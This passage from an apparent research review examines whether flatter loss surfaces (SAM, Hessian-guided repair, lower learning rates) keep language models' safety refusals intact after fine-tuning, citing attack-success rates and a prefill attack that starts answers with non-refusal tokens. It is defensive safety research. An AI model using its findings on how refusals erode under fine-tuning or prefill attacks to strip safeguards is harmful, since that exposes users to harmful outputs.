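| Nothing | 26.6% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Random neurons | 26.9% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All weights | 25.6% | 13.0% | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected neurons | 27.3% | 13.9% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Flattening random neurons made almost no difference, so the choice of neurons matters. On unfamiliar requests, flattening only the selected neurons beat flattening all the weights. This supports the claim that uniform flattening is wasteful, though the advantage was only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The results don't support the claim that uniform flattening harms the model, because it beat ordinary training in every column. On familiar requests, it also beat the selective method, which did worse than no flattening according to one judge.

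Flattening reduced attack success much less than changing the training signal did. Yang and colleagues also added a separate reward model to DPO, which cut attack success on unfamiliar requests from 28.8% to 17.3%, as measured by MD-Judge. Selective flattening then lowered it to 16.0%.

They also measured curvature, which Guo's team did not do for their remedies. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO (a version designed for noisy preferences), and 6.2 after their own method. By the quadratic formula, a fall from 9.5 to 6.2 would let a model's weights move about 23% further for the same damage. Some of the fall may also reflect a closer fit to the training data, which can make the loss look flatter.

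The main experiments test whether preference training that lowers sharpness makes a model safer on new requests and when trained on noisy labels. None of them fine-tunes the finished model on new data, so they don't show whether its refusals would persist after a customer fine-tunes it.

### Using curvature to repair a model

Curvature can also guide a repair after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues, in the same 2025 study that compared maps of the harmful-text loss, start with a fine-tuned model and raise its loss on harmful answers while protecting what it has learned. Their update is approximately

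Δθ = H⁻¹ g,

where H is the Hessian of the loss on benign examples and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. The inverse shrinks movement in directions where benign behaviour is sensitive.

Suppose g has a component of 1 along each of two weights, and the benign loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The update moves the weights by 0.01 and 1, respectively. This raises the harmful loss by 1.01 to first order and the benign loss by about 0.5. A plain gradient step that raised the harmful loss by the same amount would move each weight by 0.505 and raise the benign loss by about 12.9.

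In practice, Bach's team work only on the LoRA weights and approximate the inverse from successive gradients. The repair worked well on three models they had fine-tuned on Dolly, a benign dataset. It cut the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 25.5% to 3.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 21.4% to zero on Llama-2 7B. The loss on Dolly rose by only 0.1 to 0.2.

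The repaired Qwen model had a VISAGE score of 56.1, compared with 21.1 after plain LoRA and 32.1 for SaLoRA, the best of the rival defences tested. So its refusals were much more robust to random changes to the weights. Part of the gain reflects a lower rate of harmful answers before the changes. The main experiments also don't test the repaired models after further fine-tuning.

The repair only partly restored the model's resistance to a different attack. When Bach's team started Llama 3.1's answers with four tokens that didn't belong to a refusal, the repaired model complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 78.4% after plain LoRA and 47.4% for the original model.

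This method uses the curvature of the benign loss to choose an update direction, without flattening the loss surface. Its success is evidence that curvature is useful for planning an update, but doesn't show whether sharpness caused the loss of refusals.

### Flatter pretrained models forget less

The clearest evidence that lower curvature protects a model comes from pretraining. Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with SAM or with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and then fine-tuned them on new data. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on general text, and compared models that had learned the new data equally well. Fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on code raised this loss by about 0.5 if the model was pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if it was pretrained with SAM.

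OLMo-2-1B was also trained for another 50 billion tokens, either with SAM or with the original recipe. The SAM model started with a slightly lower benchmark average, 42.9 compared with 43.2, but lost less of it in later fine-tuning. Forgetting was 31% lower after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% lower after another and 35% lower after general instruction data, but no lower after music data.

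Unlike Guo's team, Watts and colleagues checked whether the intervention had lowered the relevant curvature. In the 60-million-weight models, SAM reduced the curvature of the general-text loss along the actual fine-tuning update. Higher pretraining learning rates did the same and also reduced forgetting.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a related pattern in larger models. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. A lower rate keeps training stable at higher curvature, so sharpness can rise. Rofin's team estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after a later fine-tune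 increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues find the timing convincing but accept that it doesn't prove the lower rate caused the rise in sharpness.

Both studies measure forgetting of general abilities, which does not always match the loss of refusals. Guo's team measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Qwen baseline lost most of its refusals with little forgetting. Its attack success rate rose from 7% to 64%, while its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70%. Training the Llama baseline on 5,000 examples instead of 100 lowered its MMLU score from 55% to 28%, close to guessing, but did not raise its attack success rate, which went from 75% to 71%.

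Most refusal training happens after pretraining, so a flat general-text loss at the end of pretraining doesn't guarantee a flat refusal loss.

### Do these methods just keep updates small?

By the quadratic formula, a shorter update limits damage just as lower curvature does. To credit flatness, a study has to measure both.

Guo's results fit the simpler explanation well. In 11 of the 12 combinations of starting model and dataset size, the three training methods ranked the same on refusals and on MMLU, with LoRA best, adaptive SAM next and ordinary training worst. We would expect this if LoRA and adaptive SAM changed the model less overall, but also if flatness protected both abilities. Guo's team report neither the length of the updates nor how well each model learned Alpaca, and a model that had learned almost nothing would also have kept its refusals.

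Experiments with learning rates add to the evidence that keeping updates small helps. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at different learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at lower rates kept more of their general abilities, and their internal states had changed less. The team argue that update size can't trivially explain the difference, because models with the same training loss have moved equally far towards the objective. But models can reach the same loss with different amounts of change to their weights. Those trained at lower rates may have reached it with smaller changes, without any special training for flatness.

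The size of the update can't be the whole explanation, however. Chen and colleagues' harmful update to Qwen was far shorter than the update to its long-context version, yet its direction was much more dangerous. Antibody raised mathematics accuracy while reducing harmful answers, so it must have suppressed the part of the update that came from harmful examples rather than just the update as a whole. In the pretraining experiments, SAM lowered the curvature along the update, which doesn't depend on the update's length. This is good evidence that flatness helped reduce forgetting of general text, although the updates may also have been shorter.

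A fair test for refusals would start with two versions of one chat model, one trained with SAM on its refusal loss. Researchers would fine-tune both on Alpaca at several learning rates and compare runs with the same Alpaca loss and the same update length. If the SAM version still refused more often, and its refusal loss had less curvature along the update, that would strongly suggest that sharpness contributes to the loss of refusals. If the difference disappeared, developers could get the same protection from a lower learning rate, without SAM's extra computation.
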